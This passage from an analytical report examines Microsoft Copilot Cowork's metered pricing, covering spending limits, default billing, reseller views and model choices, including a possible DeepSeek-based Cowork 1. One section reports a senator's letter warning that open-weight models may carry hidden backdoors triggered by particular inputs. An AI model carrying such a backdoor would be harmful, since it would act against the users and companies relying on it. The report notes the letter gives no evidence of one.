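Light users may also be more willing to overpay than the example assumes. *Paying too much and being happy about it* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2006) examined whether customers choose the plan that is cheapest for them. Its main dataset covered 10,882 customers of a European internet provider that offered three plans. Two had a data allowance and a charge for each megabyte beyond it, and the third was a flat rate for unlimited use. The study compared each customer's bill with what the same usage would have cost on the other plans.

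*Managing Your Customer's Tariff Choice* reports that over three months, about 28% of customers on the flat rate would have paid less on another plan, compared with about 6% of those on the plan with the smallest allowance. More than half of the customers who overpaid for a flat rate paid at least twice what they needed to. Yet they were not significantly more likely to leave the provider. Customers whose plan was too small left at roughly four to eleven times the rate of those on the right plan.

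A survey of 941 customers pointed to three reasons for preferring a flat rate. A flat rate insures people against an unusually expensive month. People also enjoy a service more when they aren't watching the cost go up (the "taxi-meter effect"). And some overestimate how much they will use.

At least the first of these applies to companies, since a finance department may well pay extra for a bill it can predict. Microsoft expected customers to want flat rates when it published an article on AI pricing in about early 2025, while it was already selling metered agents. It wrote that new customers often want to pay as they go, but once they see the value they come back and ask, "Will you give me a flat rate instead?" Microsoft advised customers to switch to a subscription when metered use became more expensive, but Cowork customers have no such subscription to switch to.

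The evidence from households has limits. Someone who pays $59 for $10 worth of tasks is overpaying by more than most of the internet customers probably did, and companies employ people to notice overpayment. *The Effect of a Service Provider's Competitive Market Position on Churn* found that, among 21,490 customers of a more expensive internet provider, those who overpaid for a flat rate left more often. Lambrecht and Skiera also cite a telephone study in which far more customers wrongly chose metered service than wrongly chose a flat rate. So a preference for flat fees would slow adverse selection, but I wouldn't count on that preference to stop it.

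### Whether a meter deters worthwhile work

The best evidence on how people respond to metering also comes from internet access. In *Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband*, Nevo, Turner and Williams (2016) used hourly records for about 55,000 subscribers to study plans with a monthly fee, a data allowance and a price for each gigabyte beyond it.

Data within the allowance is free, but using it brings a subscriber closer to the point where charges begin. To see whether people take this into account, the researchers compared usage on the last day of one billing month with usage on the first day of the next, when the allowance resets. Subscribers who had nearly reached their allowance used about 20% less on the last day. Those with plenty left used about 10% more, since their unused data was about to expire.

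Subscribers did not place much value on the data they gave up. On average, they would have paid only 36 cents a month for another gigabyte of allowance, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Demand for residential broadband*, a plain-language account of the study. In the study's simulations, metering reduced use without leaving subscribers much worse off than if every plan were unlimited. It generally shifted some of the benefit from subscribers to the provider, and how much depended on the price of the unlimited plans.

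Metering also seems to affect the users it is meant to restrain. *Usage-Based Pricing of Residential Broadband*, a study of more than 75,000 subscribers by Malone, Turner and Williams, found that metering reduced use and limited growth among the most extreme users.

These results support Lamanna's case, but they may not apply to Cowork. A subscriber who is short of data can skip the least interesting video, while an employee, before running tasks, often can't tell which are least valuable and doesn't know what they will cost. A $5 task that saves half an hour for someone who costs $60 an hour is worth $30, so skipping it loses the company $25.

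Employees who use Cowork don't pay the bill themselves. A household pays for each extra gigabyte of data it uses, but an employee notices Cowork's price only if the employer limits spending or asks about it. If the employer does neither, the employee has as little reason to save under metered pricing as under a flat fee. If the limits are strict, the employee may avoid even useful tasks, because the company gets the savings while the employee faces awkward questions about the bill. AvePoint, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, writes that every AI task "now carries an economic decision" that most knowledge workers have never had to make.

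No published study has measured how usage-based pricing affected use of Cowork. Evidence from software engineers suggests that people who limit their use of agents could save less time. In the survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, technical staff who used agents only for coding reported saving a median of three hours, compared with ten for those who also used them for two or more other activities. People who find agents useful probably try more things with them, so the wider use may not have caused all of the difference. Still, I would expect usage-based pricing to discourage this kind of experimenting.

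Heavy use is not always productive, though. The same study could not link around 40% of tokens to engineers' output, although some may have gone on useful reading or analysis. In a simulation of software teams, *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) found that spending on agents was highest relative to developers' pay when the agents were assumed to perform poorly. Those teams were cheaper than human developers alone in fewer than half of the scenarios. Lamanna described his heaviest users as "way productive", and some surely are, but the number of tasks they run doesn't show how productive they are.

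### Tiers and allowances

The fourth premise is the weakest. The table shows four ways to collect the same $5,900 from the 100 users in the example, leaving aside the licence fee and any change in how much people use Cowork.

| Pricing | Each light user pays | Each heavy user pays |
|---|---|---|
| One flat fee | $59 | $59 |
| Two tiers, with a limit on the cheaper one | $10 | $500 |
| Flat fee that includes $50 of use, with a meter beyond it | $14 | $464 |
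| Meter from the first task | $10 | $500 |

In the third row, Microsoft's costs within the allowance are $900 for light users and $500 for heavy ones, an average of $14 per person. Heavy users pay separately for their other $450 of use. Light users pay a fixed bill that is only $4 more than they cost. This removes nearly all of the subsidy that makes a single fee unattractive.

Computer companies have long used such arrangements. One of Oi's examples was IBM, which charged a monthly rent that included a set amount of computer time and billed for any more. Consumer AI plans limit use over a rolling period and charge higher fees for higher limits, as *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) describes. Some plans slow the service for heavy users instead of charging them extra. That could suit Cowork well, because an employee who has closed the laptop may not notice if a task takes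 an extra half hour.

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a survey of AI companies' published prices, accepts the first part of Lamanna's argument. It says a uniform price per user creates pressure to control consumption, because some customers use far more than others. But a quota also controls consumption, and Gamma moved from a flat fee per user to a subscription with a quota. It was the only one of seven companies whose type of pricing changed over the period the survey could track.

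Microsoft uses allowances for some models in Copilot Chat and Office, and in GitHub's subscriptions. The Researcher and Analyst agents, which also work through many steps, are still included in the licence, so Microsoft can offer an agent without charging for each task. Their jobs are narrower than Cowork's, though, so their costs probably vary less. In March, Microsoft had planned to include some Cowork usage in the licence.

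Metering from the first task has some advantages over including an allowance. Even a small allowance costs money. At list prices, $5 of included use a month for each of 30 million Copilot licences would come to $150 million a month if everyone used all of it. The broadband study suggests that people use more when an allowance is about to expire. A quota can also run out in the middle of a long task, although a spending limit on a metered service can cause the same problem.

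With tiered plans, a user who costs $300 a month has to choose between a plan that is too small and one that is too expensive, and adding more tiers to fix this brings the pricing closer to charging by usage. An allowance with no way to buy more would stop the most active employees from doing work that may be worth far more than it costs. Any workable flat-fee plan therefore has to either charge extra for heavy use or restrict it.

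If Lamanna meant by "the only way" just that a flat fee for unlimited use could not work, he was right. Use varies, tasks are expensive enough for the variation to matter, and unlimited use at one price would probably attract the customers who cost the most. But he was defending Cowork's actual pricing, which includes no use in a flat fee, and none of these reasons rules out a flat fee that includes some use.

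A better defence would be that Microsoft didn't yet know how much people would use Cowork once their employers were paying. If it set the allowance too high, it could lose a lot of money, and customers would resent a later cut. Charging by usage avoids that risk while Microsoft learns how much people use the product. This is a sensible reason to start that way, but it gets weaker with each month of billing data.

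## Forecasting and limiting the bill

A company can cap its monthly Cowork spending, but it can't find out what a task will cost before running it. Microsoft provides estimates, a running count and a bill, but only a spending limit stops further spending.

| Figure | What Microsoft provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before a task | Ranges for light, medium and heavy tasks, and a planning spreadsheet | No price for a particular task |
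| Running count during a task | The /cost command | Approximate |
| Bill afterwards | A dashboard and a monthly charge | The company has already spent the money |
| Ceiling | Monthly limits for groups and users | No limit for a single task |

### Estimates before a task

The model is the only one of the four inputs to a task's price that the employee chooses in advance. The amount of context, the number of tool calls and the runtime depend on what happens during the run, as Webster points out in *Pay-by-Consumption Is Here. Here's How You Stay in Control*. Microsoft also says that its estimators don't guarantee final costs.

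Employees can still influence what a task costs. Webster, who works for a company that sells Microsoft services, recommends specifying the files, the date range and the output. He also offers a prompt for getting a rough range of credits from Copilot Chat, which costs nothing extra. He argues that even the model can't determine the cost in advance, so the estimate is better for choosing between tools than for setting a budget.

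A month's spending is easier to forecast than a single task, because cheap and expensive runs partly cancel out. If Cowork tasks vary as much between runs as Smékal's coding tasks did, the $115 cost of the illustrative 30-task month described earlier would typically vary by about 10%, or $12, through chance alone. For 100 employees with that usage, the total would vary by about 1%.

One more heavy task, at the 2,500 credits assumed in that example, adds $25. Forecasting errors are therefore more likely to come from misjudging how many tasks people run, and how large they are, than from variation between runs of the same task. A company learns the number and size of tasks mostly by tracking its own employees' use for a few months.

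### The running count

An employee who types /cost in a Cowork conversation sees roughly how many credits that conversation has used so far. The command appeared in the Frontier version in the week of the launch. By late August it also showed the employee's total for the month, the share of the monthly limit left and the date the limit resets, according to ilyagrebnov. The command is free to run, but its estimate is "not a billing record".

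In October, Microsoft added a "Usage details" panel to Cowork that charts an employee's daily use and compares their use with their group's (Quickenden, 2026, *How to check your Cowork usage*). The panel is better for tracking use over a month, while /cost is better for checking what one task used.

The table shows some published readings. The first three come from futurework.blog's *New in Cowork* (2026), and the last from Judson Althoff's Ignite demonstration, described earlier.

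| Work | Credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of a blog post | 60.8 | $0.61 |
| The same post when finished | 310.4 | $3.10 |
| An Excel analysis turned into slides, a Word document, a dashboard, emails and Teams messages | Over 1,300 | Over $13 |
| Althoff's preparation for a keynote | About 10,000 | About $100 |

An early reading of credit use can be misleading. For the blog post, further research, screenshots and extra text cost four times as much as the first draft. The blogger still calls it a light task, but its 310 credits put it just inside the medium range in Microsoft's launch post. The Excel analysis used close to the 1,200 credits that Microsoft's spreadsheet assumes for a heavy task.

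These readings come from a blogger who is enthusiastic about Cowork and an executive who sells it, so they show what tasks can cost but not what a typical employee spends. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot Cowork shows task credit use before limits bite* suggests that people in a pilot run /cost on three representative tasks and record the outcome and the time spent reviewing it. Three tasks are too few to base a budget on, but the review time is worth recording because it can cost more than the credits.

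### Mark Wilson's two estimates

*Copilot Cowork just got a price tag* gives two estimates of what the last month of the free preview would have cost for Wilson, the Node4 employee whose slide deck failed. The estimate from /cost was about half the one from a tool by Josh Cook, an independent expert on Microsoft products. Wilson had been away for two weeks of that month.

Different assumptions about heavy tasks could explain some of the gap. Wilson's article gives 2,500 credits for a heavy task, about twice the figure in Microsoft's spreadsheet. If Cook's tool used the higher figure, its estimate for someone who ran mostly heavy tasks would have roughly doubled. In the illustrative month, though, switching to the spreadsheet's figures lowers the cost by only 27%, from $115 to $84.

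The /cost figure is probably closer, because it draws on what happened in each conversation. But Wilson had no invoice to compare it with, and it's easy to miss some conversations when adding them up. The analysis also used around 10% of his tokens. The free command is better for checking a single task.

### The bill and the dashboard

The authoritative cost figure comes after the work is done. Microsoft uses any prepaid credits first, then charges the rest to an Azure subscription. A company can link different groups to different subscriptions so that each department pays for its own use. But to change how an existing policy is billed, an administrator has to delete it and create a new one, according to Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*.

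Before the invoice arrives, administrators can check a dashboard that shows credits by user, group and service, including each user's daily use, number of sessions and limit. According to Heil's *Copilot Spending Policies* (2026), it refreshes every four hours. Althoff used about 5,000 credits an hour, so someone working at his pace could spend another $200 between updates.

Azure's tools can also warn a company when it is likely to exceed its budget by the end of the month, or when its spending suddenly jumps, as CIAOPS's *Stop Azure Billing Surprises* explains. These alerts are based on money spent in Azure, so they are less useful while a company is still using prepaid credits.

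Companies that want to build their own forecasts have less to work with. In October, Microsoft released a preview of a programming interface for managing credits, but it gives no prices, invoices or forecasts, according to *Your Copilot budget has no owner. Until it runs out* (Heil, 2026). *Managing Copilot Spending Policies with Microsoft Graph and PowerShell (Preview)* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reports that in early November, administrators could look up a user's balance only if they already knew which user to check, and the balances weren't yet reliable.

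Microsoft gives managers access to usage and cost data by default, according to its notice *MC1400825* (2026). In Germany, however, the works council, which represents employees, may have a say in how a company uses reports that show one person's use on a particular day.

### Althoff's $100 session at a company of 6,000

Shelton, who advises companies on Microsoft licences, calculated three scenarios. The most cautious is the one mentioned earlier, in which one in ten employees at a company of 6,000 uses Cowork as much as Althoff every week. All three assume that every session costs $100, that the company pays list price and that nobody reaches a limit.

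| Who does as much as Althoff | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every employee, once a week | 6,000 × $100 × 52 | $31.2 million |
| Every employee, once a month | 6,000 × $100 × 12 | $7.2 million |
| One employee in ten, once a week | 600 × $100 × 52 | $3.12 million |
| Copilot licences for all, for comparison | 6,000 × $30 × 12 | $2.16 million |

The first scenario is implausible, as Shelton himself says. The second is closer to ordinary use than it looks, because one such session a month uses 10,000 credits per person, slightly less than the 11,500 in the illustrative month of 30 tasks. But it is unrealistic to assume that all 6,000 employees use Cowork this much.

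The credits would cost as much as the licences if about 415 people, or 7% of the company, did one such session every week. A company with many consultants or analysts could easily have that many heavy users. However, Althoff's session also included programming and an Autopilot agent, so $100 is too high an estimate for Cowork alone.

A limit makes the worst case much easier to calculate. If this company allowed each employee 4,000 credits a month, it would pay at most $2.88 million a year for credits.

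### "Off by default" and "uncapped by default"

Microsoft says Cowork is "off by default", while *Copilot Cowork just got a price tag* says spending is "uncapped by default". These describe different stages of the setup.

Cowork starts switched off, and nobody can use credits until an administrator activates a spending policy, a set of rules about who may use credits, on which services and how many. During setup, the administrator can limit monthly spending or leave it unlimited. Administrators can also set a limit for each user, which is optional but which Microsoft recommends to prevent "runaway spending" by one person.

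Wilson also wrote that Cowork would stay on for people who had used it in the preview and would start incurring charges on 1 July. But this happened only where an administrator had set up billing.

Employees may see Cowork in the Copilot app before they can use it, because a separate setting controls whether it is visible. Seeing it there doesn't mean the company is paying for it.

A policy can also cover more services after an administrator creates it, because the option to include new services as they become available is on by default. In late November, Niiranen counted 14 services that a policy could cover, up from two at launch, and asked who would be "reckless enough" to leave that option on.

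The risk became more immediate with the option to pay with credits after reaching a model's limit in Copilot Chat. Microsoft planned to make this option generally available in mid-December. According to *Your Copilot budget has a leak. You built it yourself* (Heil, 2026), existing policies will include it automatically unless an administrator has turned it off. A company that created an unlimited policy so that all employees could try Cowork could then end up paying for ordinary chats as well.

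Heil adds that no single switch prevents this, so administrators have to remove the service from each policy. He sells help with this kind of setup, but Microsoft's instructions confirm that the option is on by default.

### How the limits work

In the launch post, Microsoft promises limits for the organisation, for groups and for individual users. Administrators set all three through spending policies. A policy can cover everyone or selected groups, and it can have a total limit, a limit per user or both. To give one person a different limit, an administrator puts that person in a group.

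When users reach a limit, they lose access to the services it covers until the first of the next month. The budget in Microsoft's older pay-as-you-go setup for Copilot Chat, by contrast, only triggers emails, and Microsoft warns that spending can continue past it. An administrator who knows the older system could easily confuse the two.

**Group and user limits.** Collab365 Spaces confirms that a group limit can lock out an employee who still has personal credits left. Suppose a policy covers 100 people, with a total limit of 200,000 credits and a limit of 4,000 per user. If 50 people use their full 4,000, nothing remains for the other 50. Raising the total to 400,000 would avoid the problem but double the company's maximum bill to $4,000 a month.

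**Overlapping policies.** When several policies cover the same person, only one applies. Heil says it is the one with the highest limit per user, with ties going to the largest total and then to the newest. But Microsoft describes the policy for all users as a default that applies only when no other policy does. If the policy for all users allows 4,000 credits and a policy for interns allows 500, interns get 500 under Microsoft's description and 4,000 under Heil's order. Companies that rely on a stricter limit for one group should test that it takes effect.

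Administrators can set an alert that emails chosen people when spending reaches a threshold, such as 80% of the limit. The emails then repeat every week until the month ends or someone changes the limit. Alerts don't stop spending, so they help only if a recipient has the time and authority to act.

**Credit requests.** Employees who need access or more credits can ask from inside Cowork. The administrator sees what they asked for, whether they have a licence and which policy covers them, and can then add them to a policy or raise the limit. A company can also show employees who reach a limit only a warning, or nothing (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*).

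Webster recommends setting a cap that stops a single task automatically. Microsoft's setup instructions describe only monthly limits, so one badly planned task could use up an employee's credits for the whole month. Instead of a per-task cap, administrators can set a low monthly limit, and employees can check /cost partway through a task.

### Tasks that run unattended

Someone has to be present to check /cost, but employees can set Cowork tasks to start automatically. Tasks can repeat on a schedule and, since the summer, can also start in response to an event, such as an email from a certain sender or a mention in a Teams channel.

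The cost of a scheduled task is at least predictable. A daily summary that uses 200 credits costs $2 a day, or $44 (4,400 credits) in a month with 22 working days. This is a light task by Microsoft's ranges, but it would exceed a limit of 4,000 credits on its own. Wilson, who had Cowork analyse his emails, messages and meetings every day, warned that nobody monitors usage when such tasks run.

Costs are harder to predict when an event starts the task, because they depend on what other people do. In one of Microsoft's examples, the task starts whenever a customer emails about a contract renewal. Cowork then summarises the thread, looks up the account's history, models several outcomes in Excel, and drafts a reply, a one-page brief and an email to the account team. If each run uses 500 credits, 20 emails in a month cost $100. If every message in a long exchange about a meeting time mentions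 the renewal, the repeated runs could cost more than the one for the renewal decision itself.

According to ilyagrebnov, these tasks by default prepare drafts for the employee to approve. The approval step helps prevent embarrassing emails but saves little money, since most of the computing happens before the draft is ready.

A monthly limit caps the bill from unattended tasks. But if these tasks share the limit with the employee's other work in Cowork, they can use it all up by the middle of the month. Checking the daily chart soon after setting up such a task, and giving its trigger narrow conditions, can reduce this risk.

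### Default billing for Copilot Business

For small companies, Microsoft has begun to set up Cowork billing automatically instead of leaving Cowork off until an administrator does so. Buying Copilot Business, the version of the licence for organisations with up to 300 users, creates an Azure subscription and a spending policy with a limit of 4,000 credits, or $40, per user per month. Microsoft still charges nothing until a spending policy exists, but these customers no longer have to create one.

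Microsoft announced the change on 21 September, in a notice reproduced in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026). It was to begin on 19 October for licences bought directly from Microsoft and on 2 November for those bought through resellers. Microsoft then moved the reseller date to 1 December. In early November it postponed that date again, to between January and March 2027, according to *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026).

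Default billing therefore did not begin on 1 December for resellers' customers. Heil reports that it has applied to direct purchases since 19 October. Microsoft originally excluded several countries, including Germany, France and Spain, but he says the current schedule covers all markets.

January 2027 is the earliest possible month for resellers, but Microsoft has not given an exact date. It has promised them at least 30 days with a test version first, and in November it postponed that version without setting a new date.

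The change applies to extra licences as well as new subscriptions, and the automatic policy covers the whole organisation. If a company with 80 Copilot Business users and no spending policy buys one more licence, all 81 can start using credits, up to a combined $3,240 a month. Companies that already have a spending policy keep it, and Heil says the change excludes those with the enterprise Copilot licence.

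The $40 allowance is more than the licence, which costs $18 to $32 a month depending on the plan, so an employee who uses all of it would more than double what the company pays for them. But $40 is the maximum, and the company pays only for the credits people use.

As an illustration of what 4,000 credits can buy in a month, Millward reports a list from Microsoft:

- four rounds of preparation and follow-up for customer meetings
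- four sessions of sorting an inbox
- four reviews of the sales pipeline
- two responses to requests for proposals
- one customer pitch deck

That is 15 tasks at an average of 267 credits, which looks optimistic. In June, Microsoft estimated 400 to 600 credits for one customer meeting briefing. Four such briefings would leave 145 to 218 credits for each of the other 11 tasks, so a response to a request for proposals would have to be a light task. Cheaper models since June may explain some of the difference.

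The limit is enough for a person who uses Cowork a few times a week for small jobs. It would cover three tasks like the blogger's Excel analysis, or two-fifths of Althoff's session. That is a reasonable starting point for a company new to metered AI, and administrators or resellers can raise the limit for people who need more.

Lowering the limit may be harder. Microsoft says a reseller can set it to zero to prevent all spending, but Heil relays one administrator's report that the settings page rejected zero and required at least 2,000 credits per user. He suggests testing this, and creating a policy before buying licences so that the automatic policy never takes effect.

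### How resellers and customers have reacted

Microsoft attributed the second delay to feedback from its resellers, who have a direct interest in getting the limits right. When a customer buys through a reseller, the usage charges appear on the reseller's invoice, and Heil says the reseller carries the financial responsibility. If the customer refuses to pay an unexpected bill, the reseller has to deal with it first.

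John Snyder of the reseller Net Friends told the trade publication CRN that the change was "unlikely to be a big deal" because the affected clients already pay for Azure by use. He added that these clients ask a lot of questions about both fixed and metered charges. Chris Regan of B&R Business Solutions, another reseller, said that customers' initial shock at Cowork's pricing had subsided and that more of them were asking for the product.

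Chris Miller of ATB Technologies told Millward that his company monitors clients' usage so that they don't get a $5,000 bill at the end of the month. He also argued that metering can be cheaper than licences, since as many as 80% of a client's users might be wasting theirs. That saving doesn't apply to Cowork, which requires the licence on top of the metered charges.

These three companies earn money by helping customers with such bills, and Regan called Cowork "a new revenue stream", so their views are better evidence that customers want advice than that customers are happy with the price. The rapid growth in the number of Copilot customers using credits suggests that the pricing hasn't deterred most of them, but it doesn't show how much each customer spends or how many employees have reached a limit.

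A company that gives Cowork to a few groups and caps everyone else at zero is rationing access, which Microsoft has itself described as a risk of metered pricing. Nicole Herskowitz, a vice president for Microsoft 365 and Copilot, defended the flat fee for ordinary Copilot features and criticised rivals for metering everyday AI work because companies "may ration access and only some people get to use AI".

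## Cheaper models and more efficient runs

A company can also cut its Cowork bill without rationing access by making each task cheaper. In June 2026 Microsoft promised a low-cost model called Cowork 1, but by early December it had not announced a release. Customers have instead had to look for savings in models from Anthropic and OpenAI and in Cowork's settings.

### Three ways to make a task cheaper

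Switching to a cheaper model lowers the price per token. At lower effort, the same model reasons less before it acts, so it produces fewer tokens. With less context or fewer tool calls, it reads fewer tokens. The table applies these changes one at a time to the 20-step task described earlier, assuming Anthropic's list prices and ideal caching.

| Change | Cost of the task |
|---|---|
| None (Opus 5) | $1.84 |
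| Opus 5.5 instead of Opus 5 | $1.22 |
| Half as much output | $1.48 |
| Tool results half as long | $1.43 |
| 10 steps instead of 20 | $0.84 |

Halving the number of steps saves the most, because the model processes the whole history again at each step. The cheaper model, shorter output and shorter tool results together reduce the cost to 70 cents.

These savings can disappear if the agent needs more steps. At Opus 5.5's prices, a 29-step run would cost slightly more than a 20-step run on Opus 5. Cowork customers also won't benefit unless Microsoft charges fewer credits for the cheaper run.

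### The model picker, effort levels and Auto

Employees can choose a model. At launch, Microsoft recommended Claude Opus 4.8 for complex work and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for drafts and quick lookups. Sonnet's list price was 40% lower per token. In a third option, Sonnet did the work and Opus reviewed it, which cost more than using Sonnet alone but probably less than using Opus throughout. Administrators can turn off individual models, so a company can prevent employees from choosing the most expensive ones.

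Effort has five levels: Light, Medium (the default), High, Extra High and Max. Cowork remembers the employee's choice for later tasks, according to ilyagrebnov, so someone who picks Max for a difficult analysis will also run the next status update at Max unless they change the setting. In Smékal's coding tests, the typical cost at the highest effort was nearly five times the cost at the lowest. Microsoft has not published a comparable figure for Cowork.

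Most people will leave the model picker on its default, Auto, which chooses for them. In June, Auto used Anthropic's models for slides and graphics and OpenAI's for research with citations, and Microsoft planned to use Cowork 1 for everyday tasks. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced that Auto could now also adjust effort at every step, at first only for customers in the Frontier programme.

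A separate model, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, makes that choice. *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry* (Nopanen, 2026) explains that the previous version receives a situation, a question and a fixed set of answers, and scores the answers instead of writing text. Nopanen considers a large language model more than such small decisions need.

The Frontier version of Auto can also split a complex task among several agents that work in parallel on different models. Splitting the task could make it more expensive, as it did in *Same Context, Different Agents*, though using cheaper models for the simple parts would offset some of the extra cost.

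Switching to a cheaper model partway through a task can also raise the cost, because it loses the cache. At the last step of the 20-step example, Sonnet 4.6 would read the context at full price, for about 35 cents, while Opus 4.8 could read it from its cache for about 6 cents. Auto is therefore likely to save more by choosing the right model at the start, or by giving a second agent a separate, short context.

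In Copilot Chat, Microsoft pays for the model that Auto picks, but in Cowork the customer does. Spataro (2026) says in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Auto balances "quality, speed, and cost", but Microsoft doesn't say how much weight cost gets or whether "cost" means Microsoft's or the customer's.

GitHub's *Getting more from each token* gives more detail about Auto in GitHub Copilot, which picks a model based on how difficult the work is and on each model's price, speed, error rate and current load. If Cowork's version is similar, the price of a task could depend partly on how busy Microsoft's servers are.

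### Cowork 1

In its launch post on 16 June, Microsoft said Cowork 1 would arrive "in the coming weeks" and handle everyday tasks "at a substantially lower cost". It described Cowork 1 as a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that it had trained further for this work. Microsoft did not name the existing model or give a price in the post.

The same day, Microsoft told Axios that it was exploring a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or another open-source model. It expected to offer a lower-cost model within weeks and said it would confirm its choice then.

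These descriptions very likely refer to the same project. Both were of a cheap, fine-tuned model on the same schedule, and both mentioned reducing bias. Foley called Cowork 1 a Microsoft-developed model, which is consistent with this if Microsoft did the fine-tuning. But Microsoft never publicly said that Cowork 1 was based on DeepSeek.

Microsoft may not have decided which model to use. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft evaluates different open models for Cowork* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was testing a broader set of open models and had not put any of them into production. Microsoft was building Cowork so that it could swap the model without replacing the harness. The tests also put pressure on Microsoft's own model developers, whose models would have to compete with ones that anyone can download.

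Microsoft had promised Cowork 1 within weeks, but the wait lasted months. Microsoft's release log, last updated on 24 August, still listed it as "coming soon". A month later, Quickenden (2026) wrote in *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* that Microsoft's own models were coming soon. Microsoft's November announcement of new models for Cowork didn't mention Cowork 1.

On 3 December, Microsoft's Copilot roadmap listed several launches of Anthropic and OpenAI models since May, but not Cowork 1. A release would probably have been listed, so Cowork 1 seems not to have come out by early December. Microsoft removes both postponed and cancelled features from the page, so the absence doesn't show which happened to Cowork 1, if either. Its base model and price remain unknown.

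### Running DeepSeek on Azure

If Microsoft chose DeepSeek, it planned to make the model optional and run it entirely on Azure. Prompts and files would stay in Microsoft's cloud, under the same security and data-residency controls as other Azure services. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so Microsoft can run a copy without sending anything to DeepSeek.

In June, this would have been an advantage over Claude, because Anthropic processed the prompts that Cowork sent to its models. Microsoft announced only on 5 November that it was bringing Claude in Copilot into its EU Data Boundary.

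Some objections to Chinese models concern the models themselves, so they apply wherever the models are hosted. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Cotton named Copilot Cowork and described Microsoft as one of the federal government's largest information technology suppliers. The office warned that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger) and that audits offer only limited assurance. It also said that such models write worse and less secure code for American users.

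The letter contains no evidence of a backdoor in DeepSeek V4. But the concern is more serious for an agent than for a chatbot, because Cowork can read an employee's files and send emails. Cowork's approval step would catch some harmful actions, though probably not a subtle error in a spreadsheet.

Another objection is that Chinese companies may build their models through unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites this concern. The committee's chairman and the chairman of the House Select Committee on China announced the investigation in April, and it covers DeepSeek. If the accusation is right, a company that uses DeepSeek's model benefits from the copying wherever it runs the model.

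In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the same investigators acknowledge that companies are interested in Chinese open-weight models because they can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more room for customisation.

The day after the launch, Constantin (2026) predicted in *Microsoft DeepSeek* that the plan would draw scrutiny from the Trump administration. Political pressure may have contributed to the delay of Cowork 1, but Microsoft has not given a reason. Since Microsoft sells to governments and banks as well as startups, the savings would have to be large to justify the trouble.

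### The models on offer by December

All the models Microsoft has announced as available in Cowork since launch come from Anthropic or OpenAI. The table shows the main additions. Microsoft may have since withdrawn some of the older ones.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 | GPT 5.5 (Frontier only) |
| July | None named | GPT-5.6 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
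| November | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra |

Both GPT-6.2 models began rolling out to Cowork customers worldwide on 20 November, according to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026).

Customers got a cheaper model, though not the one Microsoft had promised. At list prices, the 20-step example costs 34% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2, by contrast, cost far more per task than Opus 5.5 in Singh and colleagues' study of professional assignments.

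Microsoft can also change the default model. In July, it made GPT-5.6 the preferred model across Copilot, including Cowork, two months after making Claude the default in several of the same applications, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. If a company leaves everyone on Auto, its cost per task can therefore change.

### Microsoft's test against Claude Cowork

Microsoft's main evidence that Cowork is cheap is its own June test, in which Copilot Cowork cost on average 30–40% less per prompt than Claude Cowork with the Microsoft 365 connector. The 125 runs covered 12 light, medium and heavy prompts, and both products used Opus 4.8.

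If Microsoft divided the runs evenly, it ran each prompt about five times in each product. If Cowork's costs vary between runs as much as Smékal's did, chance would typically shift the overall result by only about 5%, which is too little to explain the difference. The choice of prompts matters more, because a different set might favour Anthropic. Microsoft picked the 12 prompts and hasn't published them.

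Microsoft's comparison also priced the two products differently, applying its own unpublished rates to Copilot Cowork and Anthropic's public token rates, plus connector use, to Claude Cowork. The published result doesn't show whether Copilot Cowork came out cheaper because it used fewer tokens or because Microsoft's rates are lower than Anthropic's list prices.

Microsoft says in its launch post that Cowork is "designed to be more accurate", but its description of the test covers only cost, not quality. Quality could differ even with the same model, because the harness controls which files the model receives. An agent that stops searching early costs less to run but may miss something.

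The comparison also excludes the licence fee. If a prompt costs $5 in Claude Cowork and 35% less in Copilot Cowork, a company that bought the $30 Copilot licence only for Cowork would need about 17 prompts per employee each month to recover the fee. This calculation excludes any subscription fee the company pays Anthropic.

### Redress Compliance's estimate

*What Microsoft Copilot Cowork Really Costs* (Filipsson, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Redress Compliance, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares a year of credits for 200 users with buying the same models directly from Anthropic. The credits cost about $271,000, while direct access costs about $35,000 with Opus 4.8 or $21,000 with Sonnet 4.6.

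| | Microsoft's test | Redress Compliance's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to Copilot Cowork | Claude Cowork, a finished agent | Claude models, without an agent |
| Basis | 125 runs | Assumed tasks and token counts |
| Copilot Cowork's price | Internal logs and rates | Microsoft's planning ranges from June |
| The alternative's price | Tokens and connector use | Tokens only |
| Result for Copilot Cowork | 30–40% cheaper | About 8 times as expensive as Opus, 13 times as Sonnet |

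Filipsson says the gap exists because a credit also pays for everything around the model, including the systems that manage identity and access, and is "not Microsoft overcharging for the model". A company that bought only the model would have to build and run the rest itself. He estimates that this could take one or two engineers plus infrastructure, which for 200 users would often cost more than it saved. Building makes more sense with thousands of heavy users, because the engineering cost doesn't grow in proportion.

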